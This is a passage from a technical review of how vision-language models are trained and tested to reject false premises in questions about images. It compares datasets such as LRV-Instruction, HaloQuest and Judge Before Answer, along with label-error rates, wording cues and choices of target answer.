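Liu and colleagues compared GAVIE with human judgement on 40 items. Three experts in language processing looked at the images and scored the replies of six models from 1 to 4. All three ranked the tuned model first, with average scores from 3.33 to 3.58, and InstructBLIP second, with averages from 2.48 to 3.00. GAVIE's GPT-4 scores produced the same top two but ranked some weaker models differently from the experts.

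Individual scores are much less dependable. When the team ran GAVIE five times on the same replies, the accuracy scores had an average standard deviation of 2.42 points for the tuned model, 2.46 for MiniGPT-4 and 2.42 for InstructBLIP. If these figures are right, they contradict the paper's reassurance that an item's scores stay within one grade level, such as 6 to 8 for "minor errors". Five scores between 6 and 8 have a standard deviation of at most about 1.1, so the claim cannot be true of most items.

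Averaging over many items removes most of this noise, but the averages also shifted. InstructBLIP's accuracy was 5.93 in the main comparison and 5.29 over the five runs, and LLaVA's fell from 4.36 to 3.80. Shifts of this size are too small to erase gaps of three or four points between models, but they could erase the 0.16-point gap between the tuned model (6.58) and LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA (6.42).

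The team tried two graders that could see the image. One of them, LLaVA-1.5, gave full marks to a reply that gave a location for a water bottle that was not there, and to another that confirmed red frames on windows whose frames are white. The open models available in 2023 accepted the same false premises as the models they were supposed to grade, which was a fair reason to prefer GPT-4 with captions.

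### Why wrong attributes are harder than absent objects

The team fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl on LRV-Instruction. The table gives GAVIE accuracy on held-out negative instructions for the tuned mPLUG-Owl and for InstructBLIP, the strongest of the 2023 models in the main comparison.

| Kind of false premise | Tuned mPLUG-Owl | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
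| Absent object | 8.90 | 5.50 |
| Wrong attribute | 6.50 | 2.18 |
| Altered knowledge | 6.25 | 2.38 |

It is not certain which model the left-hand column belongs to, because the first version of the paper gives the same 8.90 and 6.50 but describes the tuned model as MiniGPT-4. Either way, the tuned model scored at least three points above InstructBLIP on each kind of false premise.

Both models did worse on wrong attributes than on absent objects, as did MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA before tuning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' vision. A model may need only a rough impression of a forest to recognize that it contains no hot air balloon. But if a question describes a woman in the picture as wearing blue trousers and a pink shirt, the model has to find her and compare her clothes with the description. The researchers conclude that future models need stronger image encoders.

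That explanation is plausible. A word like "surfboard" in the instruction also matches something in the image, which may make the whole phrase seem correct. But the two sets of instructions also differ in form and length. In the first version, questions made up 47% of the absent-object instructions and 81% of the wrong-attribute ones, and the absent-object instructions averaged 18 words, compared with 11 for the wrong-attribute ones. These differences probably matter little, since the tuned model scored almost the same on questions (6.61) as on statements and commands (6.50).

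Faulty targets may matter more. If some of the "wrong" attributes are merely unconfirmed, as with the morning sky, a good model loses marks for not denying them. The grading is also inconsistent, as GPT-4 seems to have lowered relevancy scores for inaccuracy in some cases but not others. InstructBLIP's relevancy fell from 7.22 on absent objects to 2.73 on wrong attributes, yet in the paper's sample gradings, a bare "True" in reply to a false statement scores 10 out of 10 for relevancy.

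### Results on tests made by others

A high score on held-out LRV instructions is weaker evidence of general premise rejection than a high score on a test built by others, because GPT-4 wrote both the training and test instructions from the same prompts and graded the replies using the same kind of captions. If the captions omit a wristwatch that is in the picture, the training data, the test and the grading are all based on the mistaken assumption that there is no wristwatch. A tuned model that has learned how GPT-4 phrases a rejection also has an advantage over other models. The scores do show that the model learned the behavior in its training data.

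One such test is MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions in 14 subtasks. Tuning raised accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no" from 0.55 to 0.78 for mPLUG-Owl and from 0.54 to 0.68 for MiniGPT-4. This is the paper's best evidence that the effect extends beyond the team's own data. But the questions are simple and neutral, so the gains are direct evidence only of a weaker bias toward answering "yes", and indirect evidence that the models reject false premises.

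On HallusionBench, another set of yes-or-no questions, the tuned model was right on 47% of the questions where the answer was "no", compared with 15% for LLaVA-1.5 and 11% for a newer version of MiniGPT-4. It still wrongly answered "yes" to more than half of them. Where the answer was "yes", the tuned model was slightly less accurate than LLaVA-1.5, at 88% against 92%.

AMBER, which tests objects, attributes and relations separately, shows where the negatives may have helped. The figures are F1 scores.

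| Subject of the question | mPLUG-Owl before tuning | Tuned model | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object exists | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Attributes | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Relations | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better on existence without any LRV data. The team credits its model's advantage on attributes and relations to the wrong-attribute negatives. That may be right, but the two models differ in much more than their negative instructions.

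The first version also reports results on questions in the style of POPE. The POPE questions were not yet public, so the team had GPT-4 write negative questions instead, which makes this closer to another test on the team's own kind of data than to an independent one. The tuned MiniGPT-4 reached an accuracy of 0.79, against 0.74 for InstructBLIP and 0.44 for MiniGPT-4 before tuning. On GQA, a benchmark of ordinary questions about photographs, the tuned model scored 0.61, close to InstructBLIP's 0.62 and well above the original MiniGPT-4's 0.44. Learning to reject false premises had not obviously made the model worse at answering questions with true premises.

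None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the negative instructions, because LRV-Instruction also added many new positive ones. The team's experiment with different proportions of positive and negative instructions provides cleaner evidence, and it belongs with the discussion of how to choose the training mix.

### The HalluciDoctor comparison

The least favorable results for LRV-Instruction came from a competing approach, *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The paper argued that adding negative instructions only suppresses the symptoms of bad training data. Its method instead removes errors from LLaVA's data by asking several models about each detail and deleting the details their answers don't support. Yu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 separately on the original LLaVA data and on LRV-Instruction, using the same settings, and tested both models on POPE.

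The supplement to *HalluciDoctor* gives accuracy and F1 for each setting. Because half of POPE's questions are about present objects, these two numbers are enough to work out how often a model said "yes" to an absent one. With A for accuracy, h for the share of present objects affirmed and f for the share of absent objects affirmed,

h = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

f = h + 1 − 2A

In the adversarial setting, the model tuned on LRV data has A = 0.607 and F1 = 0.706, so h is about 0.94 and f about 0.73.

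| POPE setting | Accuracy, LLaVA data | Accuracy, LRV data | "Yes" to absent objects, LLaVA data | "Yes" to absent objects, LRV data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.1% | 64.4% | 37% | 66% |
| Popular | 65.6% | 63.4% | 56% | 69% |
| Adversarial | 63.2% | 60.7% | 62% | 73% |

The model trained with negative instructions was less accurate in every setting and affirmed absent objects more often, the opposite of the intended effect. But it was not clearly worse at telling present objects from absent ones. The implied d′ is lower in the random setting (about 1.2 against 1.5) but slightly higher in the popular setting (1.2 against 1.0) and the adversarial setting (1.0 against 0.9). In those last two settings, the lower accuracy comes from a stronger bias towards answering "yes".

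Yu and colleagues were promoting their own method, and some features of their comparison favoured LLaVA's data. POPE and the LLaVA instructions both use COCO photographs. The amount of training may also have differed from the LRV team's, since Yu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 for 10,000 steps, while the LRV team allowed up to 20 passes through the data. But Yu and colleagues used the same settings for both datasets, and a method for reducing yes-bias should not increase it, even under unfavourable conditions.

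The wording of the negatives may explain this. If a model learns that false premises come with phrases such as "isn't he?" or with elaborate commands, it may mistake "Is there a chair in the image?" for a positive instruction and answer "yes". Nobody has tested this explanation on the model in question. *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (2024) describes a similar mismatch. It suggests that models failed on prompts that confidently state a falsehood partly because the negatives in their training data were milder questions beginning with "Is", "Are" or "Can". In both cases, a model would have learned to reject one style of false instruction rather than falsehood in general. Ahmed and colleagues also found in 2026 that LRV data did not help with blank or wrong images.

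Yu and colleagues partly reproduced the original results on MME. The LRV team reports that tuning raised MiniGPT-4's total score on the benchmark's ten perception subtasks from 582 to 896. Yu and colleagues measured a similar 870 after tuning on LRV data, but also 860 after tuning on LLaVA data, which suggests that most of the gain came from having more instruction data of any sort. The two teams disagree on mPLUG-Owl. The LRV team reports a rise from 967 to about 1,300, while Yu and colleagues measured only 1,009 after tuning on LRV data and 967 after tuning on LLaVA data.

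They also had the models describe 500 photographs in detail, and here the LRV data did reduce invented objects. After tuning on LRV data, 24.9% of the sentences in MiniGPT-4's descriptions mentioned an absent object, compared with 35.0% after tuning on LLaVA data. For mPLUG-Owl the difference was small, 30.8% against 32.6%. But wrong attributes, counted by individual details instead of sentences, rose from 10.1% to 13.6% for MiniGPT-4 and from 10.3% to 13.0% for mPLUG-Owl, even though one of the three kinds of negative instructions deals only with attributes. Correcting a user's mistake about the colour of a surfboard and getting the colour right unprompted may be more separate skills than the researchers assumed.

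When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the descriptions, it also rated them less varied after training on LRV data than after training on LLaVA data. The 30-word limit is a likely cause. A model trained only on short answers tends to write short descriptions, which leave less room for both invented content and detail.

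## Other ways to build negative instructions, and how to check that the premise is really false

Two of LRV-Instruction's weaknesses come from how its builders made it. GPT-4 had access only to the photographs' captions, and it wrote the negative instructions from different prompts than the positive ones, which may be why the two differ in wording. Anyone building such a dataset has to decide where to get facts about each image and how to turn them into false premises. Later builders chose differently, and some measured how often the resulting instructions were faulty.

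### Where the truth about the image comes from

The easiest source is text that people have already written about the image. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *CIEM*, gave ChatGPT captions from COCO and had it write factual yes-or-no questions about things in the caption, with the answer "yes", and contrastive ones about things not in the caption, with the answer "no". The prompt asked for contrastive things that have similar features, are easy to confuse or always occur together, so a caption about a grey cat might lead to a question about a black one. This produced 1.5 million question-answer pairs for 110,000 training images. Most of the questions are neutral, such as whether someone is windsurfing, but their labels depend on the same judgement about what is absent.

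Another source is an object detector, a model that searches an image for named objects. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Antidote*, used one to check pictures they had generated. A language model first took a caption and listed the objects in the scene, along with objects that usually appear in similar scenes but were to be missing from this one, such as a bridge behind a speedboat. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 then received the caption as its prompt and the missing objects as a negative prompt, a list of things to leave out.

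Image generators do not follow such lists reliably, so the team used the detector Grounding-DINO to search each picture for both sets of objects. They removed any "present" object that the detector did not find and any "missing" object that it did. They discarded about 4,000 of 14,000 examples because one or both lists were then empty. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes a later dataset made with the same generator and detector.

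With this method, the builder chooses which object will be absent and does not have to infer it from a caption that doesn't mention it. A label is wrong only if the generator draws the unwanted object anyway and the detector misses it. For illustration, if the generator drew the object in 10% of pictures and the detector missed it in a fifth of those, about 2% of the remaining labels would be wrong. The errors would probably be concentrated among small or partly hidden objects, which detectors miss most often.

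A vision-language model can also provide the facts about an image directly. It can describe things that are hard to detect as objects, such as a person's mood or the meaning of a sign, but any mistake it makes about the image goes into the data. People looking at the image are usually both the most reliable source and the most expensive.

### Templates, swaps and human writers

The simplest way to write a false premise is to put an absent object into a sentence template. For PVFH-Bench, Wang and colleagues used templates that ask, for example, whether an absent look-alike is to the left or right of a real object. Templates guarantee good grammar and a known premise, but the questions all sound alike.

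Builders can also start from a real question and swap part of it. Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro (2026) did this with questions about multi-page documents to create the VRD-UQA benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents*. Their software finds items such as dates, numbers, places and references to parts of the document. It replaces up to three of them with others of the same type from the same document, such as 2011 for 2009, and a language model then smooths the sentence. Because the new date is also in the document, a model cannot reject the question just by checking whether the date appears there. Some of the altered questions have false premises, and others have no answer in the document. The expected reply to both is "No answer", so the benchmark does not test whether a model can correct the user.

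Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) relied more on people to build *HaloQuest*. They chose unusual pictures, some photographs and some AI-generated, and had crowdworkers write two questions about each. One had to be about a subtle detail and have a clear answer. The other had to be about a visual element related to the image but be impossible to answer by looking at it. The team later sorted these unanswerable questions into those with false premises and those with insufficient context.

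HaloQuest also uses a second method, in which AI models wrote long and possibly inaccurate descriptions of the pictures. The team broke the descriptions into single statements, such as that a dog is wearing newspaper pages as a cape, and people marked each one true or false. A language model then turned the statements and verdicts into questions and answers. The false statements are useful because they are mistakes a model actually made. Finally, strong models attempted the questions, and experienced annotators discarded or rewrote the easy ones and flagged ambiguous answers.

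The resulting dataset has only 7,748 examples, 3,002 of them with false premises. Wang, Bingham and colleagues fine-tuned four models on VQA v2, a standard set of ordinary questions about pictures, with and without HaloQuest's training data. Human raters graded the models' answers to the HaloQuest questions.

| Model | HaloQuest accuracy without its data | HaloQuest accuracy with its data | VQA v2 accuracy without | VQA v2 accuracy with |
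|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 (8B) | 11.2% | 33.9% | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl (7B) | 9.7% | 25.8% | 74.2% | 74.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 10.5% | 26.6% | 71.0% | 71.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 18.3% | 35.5% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

About 2,700 false-premise examples, together with the other HaloQuest data, were enough for a large gain without visibly hurting performance on ordinary questions. The gain also carried over to POPE-style questions about other photographs. In the adversarial setting, the smaller MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.69. But HaloQuest's data seems to have helped weak models without making up for their weaknesses. Even the best tuned model got only 33% of HaloQuest's false-premise questions right, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 80.4% without any tuning, though on a subset of images without people.

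### The Judge Before Answer pipeline

*Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process with a three-stage pipeline that uses a language model to rewrite true premises as false ones. The images come from Visual Genome, as in LRV-Instruction, but the pipeline does not depend on Visual Genome's captions.

1. **Extract a premise.** The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B receives an image and a type of premise, such as a spatial relation. If the image contains something of that type, the model states it. Otherwise it outputs "NO", and the pipeline moves on to another image or type.
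2. **Write a caption around it.** The same model writes a few sentences that include the premise or centre on it. The aim is to give the next model what it needs, without a full description of the image.
3. **Write the questions.** A text-only model, Qwen3-32B, replaces the premise with an incorrect one. It then writes a question that states the false premise but asks about something else in the caption. It also writes a positive question that states the original premise, again without asking about it.

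In the elephant picture, the extracted premise might be that there are elephants on the rocks, and the caption might be "People on a deck are watching a herd of elephants on the rocks." If the text-only model replaces the elephants with zebras, the negative question could be "What are the people on the deck doing while the zebras stand on the rocks?" The positive question would say "elephants" instead of "zebras". The pipeline can also produce a target answer that analyses the premise and points out the error.

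The question must not ask about the premise directly, because "Are there zebras on the rocks?" would reveal what to check. The question about the people has an easy and partly correct answer, "They are watching them", which a model can give without checking whether there are any zebras. To reject the premise, a model has to check something the question doesn't ask about, which the models tested on PVFH-Bench often failed to do. Users' mistakes often take this form too, since people seldom ask about what they think they already know.

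Li, Fang and colleagues sort premises into thirteen subtypes at three levels, according to the abilities needed to check them. The false premises in the last column are illustrative examples based on the elephant picture.

| Level | Subtypes | A false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Entity existence, visual attributes, numerical attributes, state attributes, textual content, symbolic meaning | The umbrellas are black. |
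| Cognitive | Spatial relations, interaction relations, part–whole relations, emotional state, scene | The people have their backs to the elephants. |
| Reasoning | Logical relations, commonsense knowledge | The elephants are looking for meat to eat. |

This is much finer than LRV-Instruction's three kinds, and it covers relations and text, which builders often leave out. The levels may not run from easy to hard, though, since all the models tested scored highest on the reasoning level. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, had an overall score of 84.3% there, against 77.7% on the perceptual level and 71.2% on the cognitive one. A likely reason is that a model can use general knowledge to reject a premise such as elephants eating meat, whatever the picture shows. Such questions may do little to teach a model to check the image.

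The pipeline's weak point is that each stage relies on the output of the one before. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B makes an error about the image, the "positive" question contains a false premise, and the premise of the "negative" one may be true. Qwen3-32B never receives the image, so it cannot check whether its replacement also matches the image. Li and colleagues put worked examples in the prompts to make each step more reliable, but they give no error rate for the finished data.

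### When a "false" premise is true

An object that is missing from the annotations may still be in the picture. Hu and colleagues had three people check each of 78,120 question-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote for COCO's test images, and took the majority verdict. They found that 4.2% of the contrastive pairs, whose answer was supposed to be "no", were wrong. In one case, ChatGPT treated buildings as absent because the caption describes a green field full of people flying kites, but there are buildings in the background. Other errors came from mistaken captions, which also affected the factual pairs. Of those, 5.1% were wrong.

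COCO's object annotations should be more reliable than its captions for checking that an object is absent, because annotators were supposed to mark every instance of 80 categories. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked this by relabelling the 500 photographs used in POPE. The table covers the questions whose official answer is "no".

| How POPE chose the absent object | Object is actually present | Unclear |
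|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Among the most common objects | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Among objects that often accompany those in the picture | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The original annotators had missed people behind glass and a strip of carrot in some coleslaw. The unclear cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Harder negatives have more bad labels, and this is hard to avoid. A keyboard is a good hard negative for an image of a desk with a mouse because such desks usually have keyboards, but that also makes it more likely that the image contains one the annotator missed.

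*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Its re-annotation raised the number of objects marked in COCO by 40%. The two findings are compatible, because a photograph with four marked people and two unmarked ones is still correctly labeled as containing people. The missing objects matter more for premises about number. An instruction that mentions "the six people" would count as false under the old annotations even though it is true.

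The other main source of bad labels is a replacement that is also true. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a man and a child on a sofa, where changing "child" to "girl" may produce a sentence that still describes the picture. Synonyms and scenes with several similar things cause the same problem. In the elephant picture, whose captions disagree about the chairs, changing "green chairs" to "blue chairs" might not produce a false statement.

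Swaps within documents often leave the question answerable. Of the 2,176 altered questions that Napolitano and colleagues produced, only 593 were unanswerable. Changing 2009 to 2011, for example, may produce another answerable question if the document covers both years. The discarded questions mostly had few swaps, which makes sense because each further swap makes it less likely that the document can still answer the question.

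Dataset builders have used several kinds of check. VAD-R (last row below) is a set of questions about photographs, and half the questions can't be answered from the image. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) used one Qwen model to write the questions and another to audit the unanswerable ones.

| Dataset | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIEM | Three people per question | 4.2% of "no" labels wrong |
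| Antidote | Object detector | About 4,000 of 14,000 examples discarded |
| VRD-UQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, then human experts | 593 of 2,176 questions kept, and experts agreed with about 97% of the verdicts they reviewed |
| VAD-R | Qwen3.6-27B, then a human expert | 926 of 4,066 unanswerable questions kept, and 93 of 100 examples in the final test set confirmed correct |

Checking the questions with a model can remove most of the bad labels, but it also changes which questions remain. If Gemini misses a false premise, it labels the question answerable, and the builder discards the question. The remaining set may therefore lack the falsehoods that strong models miss. Human review of the accepted questions cannot reveal this gap, so people would also need to review a sample of the rejected ones.

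### How a small error rate teaches false denials

Even a 4% error rate can do real damage if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 negative instructions and CIEM's error rate of 4.2%, so 420 of them train the model to deny something that is in the picture. Suppose also that 100 of these errors concern buildings, because people describing a scene often leave out the buildings in the background, and that another 200 examples correctly treat a visible building as present. A third of these 300 examples would then train the model to deny a building that is there.

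Because the model has the image, it can learn which buildings the captions leave out. The errors might be distributed like this:

| Visible buildings | Wrong label ("absent") | Right label ("present") | Probability of denial with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the foreground | 10 | 190 | 10/200 = 0.05 |
| In the background | 90 | 10 | 90/100 = 0.90 |

A set of negatives that is 95.8% correct would thus train the model to deny nine out of ten background buildings. More data of the same kind would not help, because the model would only learn the captions' omissions more precisely. A random sample of 100 examples would not reveal the pattern either, because it would contain about one bad building label. It is more useful to check separately the kinds of objects annotators tend to miss, such as small, distant, partly hidden or very ordinary ones.

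False denials can also have causes other than bad labels. Hu and colleagues trained InstructBLIP on their pairs both with explanations and with bare "yes" or "no" answers. The version built on Vicuna correctly affirmed 93.4% of the factual questions before training, 87.9% after training with explanations, and only 44.2% after training with bare answers. Label errors of about 5% cannot account for the drop to 44.2%. A version built on a different language model still affirmed 86.5% after training on bare answers, so they do not always have this effect. Wu and colleagues also found in early experiments that training only on false presuppositions made a model too cautious, so they used 5,000 questions with false presuppositions and 5,000 with true ones.

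### Wording that gives the answer away

Even if every label is correct, the wording can reveal which premises are false, as phrases like "isn't he?" may have done in LRV-Instruction. This problem was already known from tests in which a model chooses between a true and a false caption for a picture. Hsieh and colleagues found that on nine of ten such tasks, two text-only models, one that scores how plausible a sentence is and one that scores its grammar, could outperform 17 models that used the image. Simple rules had generated many of the false captions, such as "The grass is eating the horse".

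For their own test, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write more natural falsehoods and then balanced what remained. For each pair of captions, they calculated the gap between the scores from each text-only model M:

g = M(true caption) − M(false caption)

With two models, each pair becomes a point on a plane. The researchers divided the plane into a grid and kept equal numbers of points from each cell and the cell opposite across the origin. The true caption was then the more plausible one as often as the false caption, so choosing by plausibility or grammar was no better than guessing. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) describes a similar procedure with three text-only models, applied to captions in which exactly one object, attribute or relation has changed.

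Instructions need a slightly different test, because each one has its own label. He and Chen gave a Qwen model each question without its image, then trained a small classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether the question was answerable. The classifier was right 90% of the time on MM-UPD, 69% on TUBench and 54% on UNK-VQA, all older benchmarks. Many of MM-UPD's unanswerable questions had been made by deleting answer options or using standard wording. Always guessing "unanswerable" would also score 54% on UNK-VQA.

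Images can also reveal whether a question is answerable. TUBench makes some questions unanswerable by blanking out cells in a table, and a classifier given only the image detected this more than 99% of the time.

To build VAD-R, He and Chen used their question-only classifier as a filter. They kept roughly the third of the questions whose labels were hardest for it to predict, which reduced 30,386 candidates to 8,357. On the final test questions, a newly trained classifier scored 48%, about the same as guessing. This rules out cues that such a classifier can detect, though a larger model with more training might detect others.

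A small set of templates increases the risk. In one training run, Ahmed and colleagues drew the questions to be refused from a bank of 36 templates, and they acknowledge that the model could have learned to recognise the templates without checking any evidence. Their grader received only the text of the replies, so it could not distinguish template recognition from evidence checking. Antidote partly addresses this problem by showing its language model earlier questions about similar scenes and instructing it not to write anything like them. Without this step, the model kept writing questions about the colour or brand of every car.

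### Matched pairs

A more direct safeguard is to pair each negative instruction with a positive one in almost the same words. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *FPCO-Dialog* for a test in which a user repeats the same mistake over several turns. They took a correct description of something in the picture and changed one word if possible, or otherwise one short phrase, such as "train" to "bus" or "right" to "left". Each altered description contains exactly one error, and the researchers reviewed all of them by hand. Judge Before Answer also writes its positive and negative questions from the same caption, but it does not require the rest of the wording to stay the same.

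A changed word can still reveal that an instruction is negative. If elephants are common in the collection and the language model often replaces them with zebras, "zebra" will appear mostly in negative instructions, and a model trained on these instructions can learn to reject any question about zebras. The choice of word also affects how hard the falsehood is to detect. Models in FPCO-Dialog corrected wrong identities more often than wrong attributes, but this difference did not persist when Ma and colleagues tried other replacement words.

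The way to remove the clue completely is to match the images as well. With an elephant photograph and a zebra photograph, two questions make four examples:

| Question | Elephant photograph | Zebra photograph |
|---|---|---|
| "What are the elephants doing?" | True premise | False premise |
| "What are the zebras doing?" | False premise | True premise |

The premise is true in half the pairs that contain a given question, and in half the pairs that contain a given photograph. A model that uses only the question or only the photograph can do no better than 50%, while a model that compares them can get all four pairs right. The image therefore adds one bit of information about whether the premise is true.

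Suitable photographs can be hard to find, especially for attributes and relations, but dataset builders can generate synthetic images instead. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) describes pairs of synthetic images made for training on captions. Both images in a pair show the same main object against the same kind of background, but only one includes a second, related object. A detector confirms what is present and absent in each. These pairs could also be used for negative instructions if each image appeared with both true and false premises, so that a model could not guess the answer from traces left by the image generator.

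## What the model should say when the premise is false

Once a dataset builder has an image and a question with a false premise, the example still needs a target answer. The choice of target determines whether the model learns to say "no", to decline or to put the user right. Suppose a user sends the elephant picture and asks, "Are the zebras on the rocks?" Five possible targets are:

| Type of response | Target answer |
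|---|---|
| Bare answer | No. |
| Plain refusal | I can't answer that question. |
| Denial with a reason | I can't answer that, because there are no zebras in the picture. |
| Correction | There are no zebras in the picture. The animals are elephants. |
| Correction and answer | The animals are elephants, not zebras, and yes, they are on the rocks. |

### Bare answers and refusals

A bare "No" is the easiest answer to grade, because a program only has to look for one word. But it does not correct the premise. If the user mistook elephants for zebras and asked whether the zebras are on the rocks, "No" is also misleading, because the animals are on the rocks.

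A bare "no" also teaches the model little. It does not identify the mistake in the question, so a model can reproduce many such answers just by saying "no" more often. That may be why one of Hu and colleagues' models failed to affirm so many true statements after training on bare answers.

A plain refusal at least adds no new falsehood. Ray and colleagues compared a system that always answered with one that could decline. When the premise was false, workers preferred the system that could decline in 78.2% of cases and the one that always answered in 1.4%. Even when the premise was true, they preferred the system that could decline by 22.7% to 4.7%, with no preference in the remaining cases. The true-premise result comes from only 22 questions, and the system that always answered got barely half of those right. Still, the workers often preferred a mistaken refusal to a mistaken answer.

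Users prefer a refusal that explains what went wrong. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) had five raters compare replies to 100 text-only questions that each made an unsupported assumption. One reply said only that the question was unanswerable. Another named the assumption, for example by saying that it could not verify that anyone sells Japanese dwarf flying squirrels. The raters clearly preferred the second. They also preferred it to a reply that gave a random sentence from a related Wikipedia article as the "reason", so they were not just rewarding length. The study did not test whether they would have preferred a correction.

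### Naming what is there instead

A correction usually gives the user more useful information than a denial, but it also requires more of the model. The model can deny that the bucket in the elephant picture is purple just by ruling out purple, but to correct the user it has to identify the actual colour. Suppose it assigns a probability of 60% to orange, 30% to red and 10% to brown. If those estimates are sound, "It isn't purple" is certain to be right, but "It's orange" has a 40% chance of being wrong.

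Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, give an example of a wrong correction from a model they had trained to correct false premises. The question described a man's T-shirt as displaying the word "SHIW". The model rightly objected, but said the word was "SHUW", when it was "SHOW". A user who trusts this correction replaces one mistake with another, and may believe the new one more firmly because the model seems to have checked.

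When a detail is unclear, a safer target response denies the premise without saying what the image shows instead. Liu and colleagues' LRV-Instruction prompt allows this because it did not require GPT-4's explanations to give the correct detail.

### Answering the question the user probably meant

The fullest response corrects the premise and then answers the question the user probably had in mind. In an example from Ma and colleagues, Qwen3.6-Plus was asked whether a cat's mouth was open, but the animal was a dog. The model corrected the mistake and then answered the question about the dog's mouth. It could safely assume the question was about the dog because the rest of the description identified the animal, and the question made as much sense for a dog as for a cat.

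The same approach works for "Are the zebras on the rocks?" but not for "How wide are the zebras' stripes?", because elephants have no stripes, so there is no similar question to answer. "What is the man in the purple shirt holding?" may have the opposite problem. If there are several men in the picture, the user could mean any of them.

A model that has learned to always follow a correction with an answer may give an irrelevant one when the image contains nothing close to what the question describes. When asked what shade of pink a woman's hair was, one of Kim, Jang and Kim's trained models correctly replied that her hair was dark blue, but added that her lips were a light pinkish-orange. This was harmless, but the same behavior could be dangerous if someone asked for the dose on a red medicine bottle and the model read out the label of a blue one.

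The model can also ask a clarifying question, such as "Do you mean the man in the orange shirt?" OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for its models' behaviour recommend such questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. Their example is an assistant that deletes all the files on a desktop when told to clean it up. A wrong guess about a photograph usually does less harm than that, and a clarifying question makes the user take another turn. Asking therefore makes most sense when several readings are about equally likely or when a mistake would be serious.

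### Why "I don't know" is the wrong target

"I don't know" is a good answer when the evidence is missing. In *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) study models that look up information to answer questions about images, and want them to reply with something like "Sorry, I cannot answer" when the retrieved knowledge is incomplete. But the elephant picture contains all the evidence a model needs to say that there are no zebras.

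An early benchmark, VQAv2-IDK, treated the two cases alike. Cha, Lee and colleagues built it in *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) by searching the human answers in VQA v2 for expressions such as "unknown", "not sure" and "none". They included any question with at least one such answer, even if other people had answered it normally. This produced 13,807 training questions and 6,624 validation questions, and the desired response to all of them was "I don't know".

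The largest category in the training set was "false questions", defined as questions about things that are not there, such as the colour of an absent bird. The team identified these by the answer "none", which is a rough guide. For example, when asked about the word on a ramp, one person answered "none", but the others read letters such as "kcm", so the premise was probably true.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote training answers from the questions and the human answers, without seeing the images. Some were proper corrections, including one stating that no utensil is holding the vegetable, which is just lying on the plate. But the scoring counted a reply as correct only if it contained an expression from a fixed list, such as "don't know", "not clear" or "sorry". The utensil correction contains none of these and would count as wrong, whereas "I don't know what the zebra is doing" would count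 as correct even though it implies that there is a zebra in the image.

Adding this data to LLaVA-1.5's training raised its overall score from 0.38% to 83.67%, but its score on false questions reached only 69.72%. GPT-4V, without this training, scored 30.62% on false questions and between 42% and 52% on the other categories. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that "I don't know" may not be a desirable answer to a false question, so some replies marked wrong may have been better than those marked right. The score doesn't measure excessive caution, since a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would get 100%. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary VQA v2 questions fell from 73.6% to 69.5%.

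If "I don't know" is the training target both for "What is the woman in the yellow dress called?" and for "What is the zebra doing?" when the image contains no zebra, the loss does not reward the model for learning a useful distinction between questions the image cannot answer and questions it contradicts. A single standard reply is easier to justify for a blank image, which contains nothing the model could use to correct the user.

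### Requests that are only partly unsound

Many requests combine something a model can answer with something it should correct or decline. Kim, Jang and Kim built the benchmark KoNA to test whether models can separate the two. Each of its 3,100 images comes with three requests. The first is a single request with one problem, and the model should correct or decline all of it. The second is a compound request that adds an answerable part to the same problem, and the model should answer that part and correct or decline only the rest. The third is the compound request with the problem fixed, and the model should answer all of it.

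KoNA has five categories of equal size. The examples are compound requests from the benchmark.

| Category | Part to answer | Part to correct or decline |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Whether the small cats on a sign are wearing collars | The request mentions three small cats, but there are two |
| Visual inaccessibility | What device a girl is holding | What is printed on it, which is too small and partly covered |
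| Universal unknown | What kind of hat a dog is wearing | Whether it is posing for a Christmas morning photo |
| Task feasibility | What toppings a pizza has | Making a similar pizza |
| Safety | What style of building a railway depot is | How to get into a parked train car unseen and without a key |

Only the first category requires the model to reject a premise. Its false premises are all close to the truth, such as a number off by one or a word with one wrong letter. The table below gives the share of requests that each model handled correctly, as judged by GPT-5-mini. All the untuned models are from 2025.

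| Model | False premise, single | False premise, compound | All categories, single | All categories, compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88% | 40% | 59% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 38% | 49% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 14% | 55% | 42% |
| InternVL3-78B | 35% | 12% | 35% | 23% |
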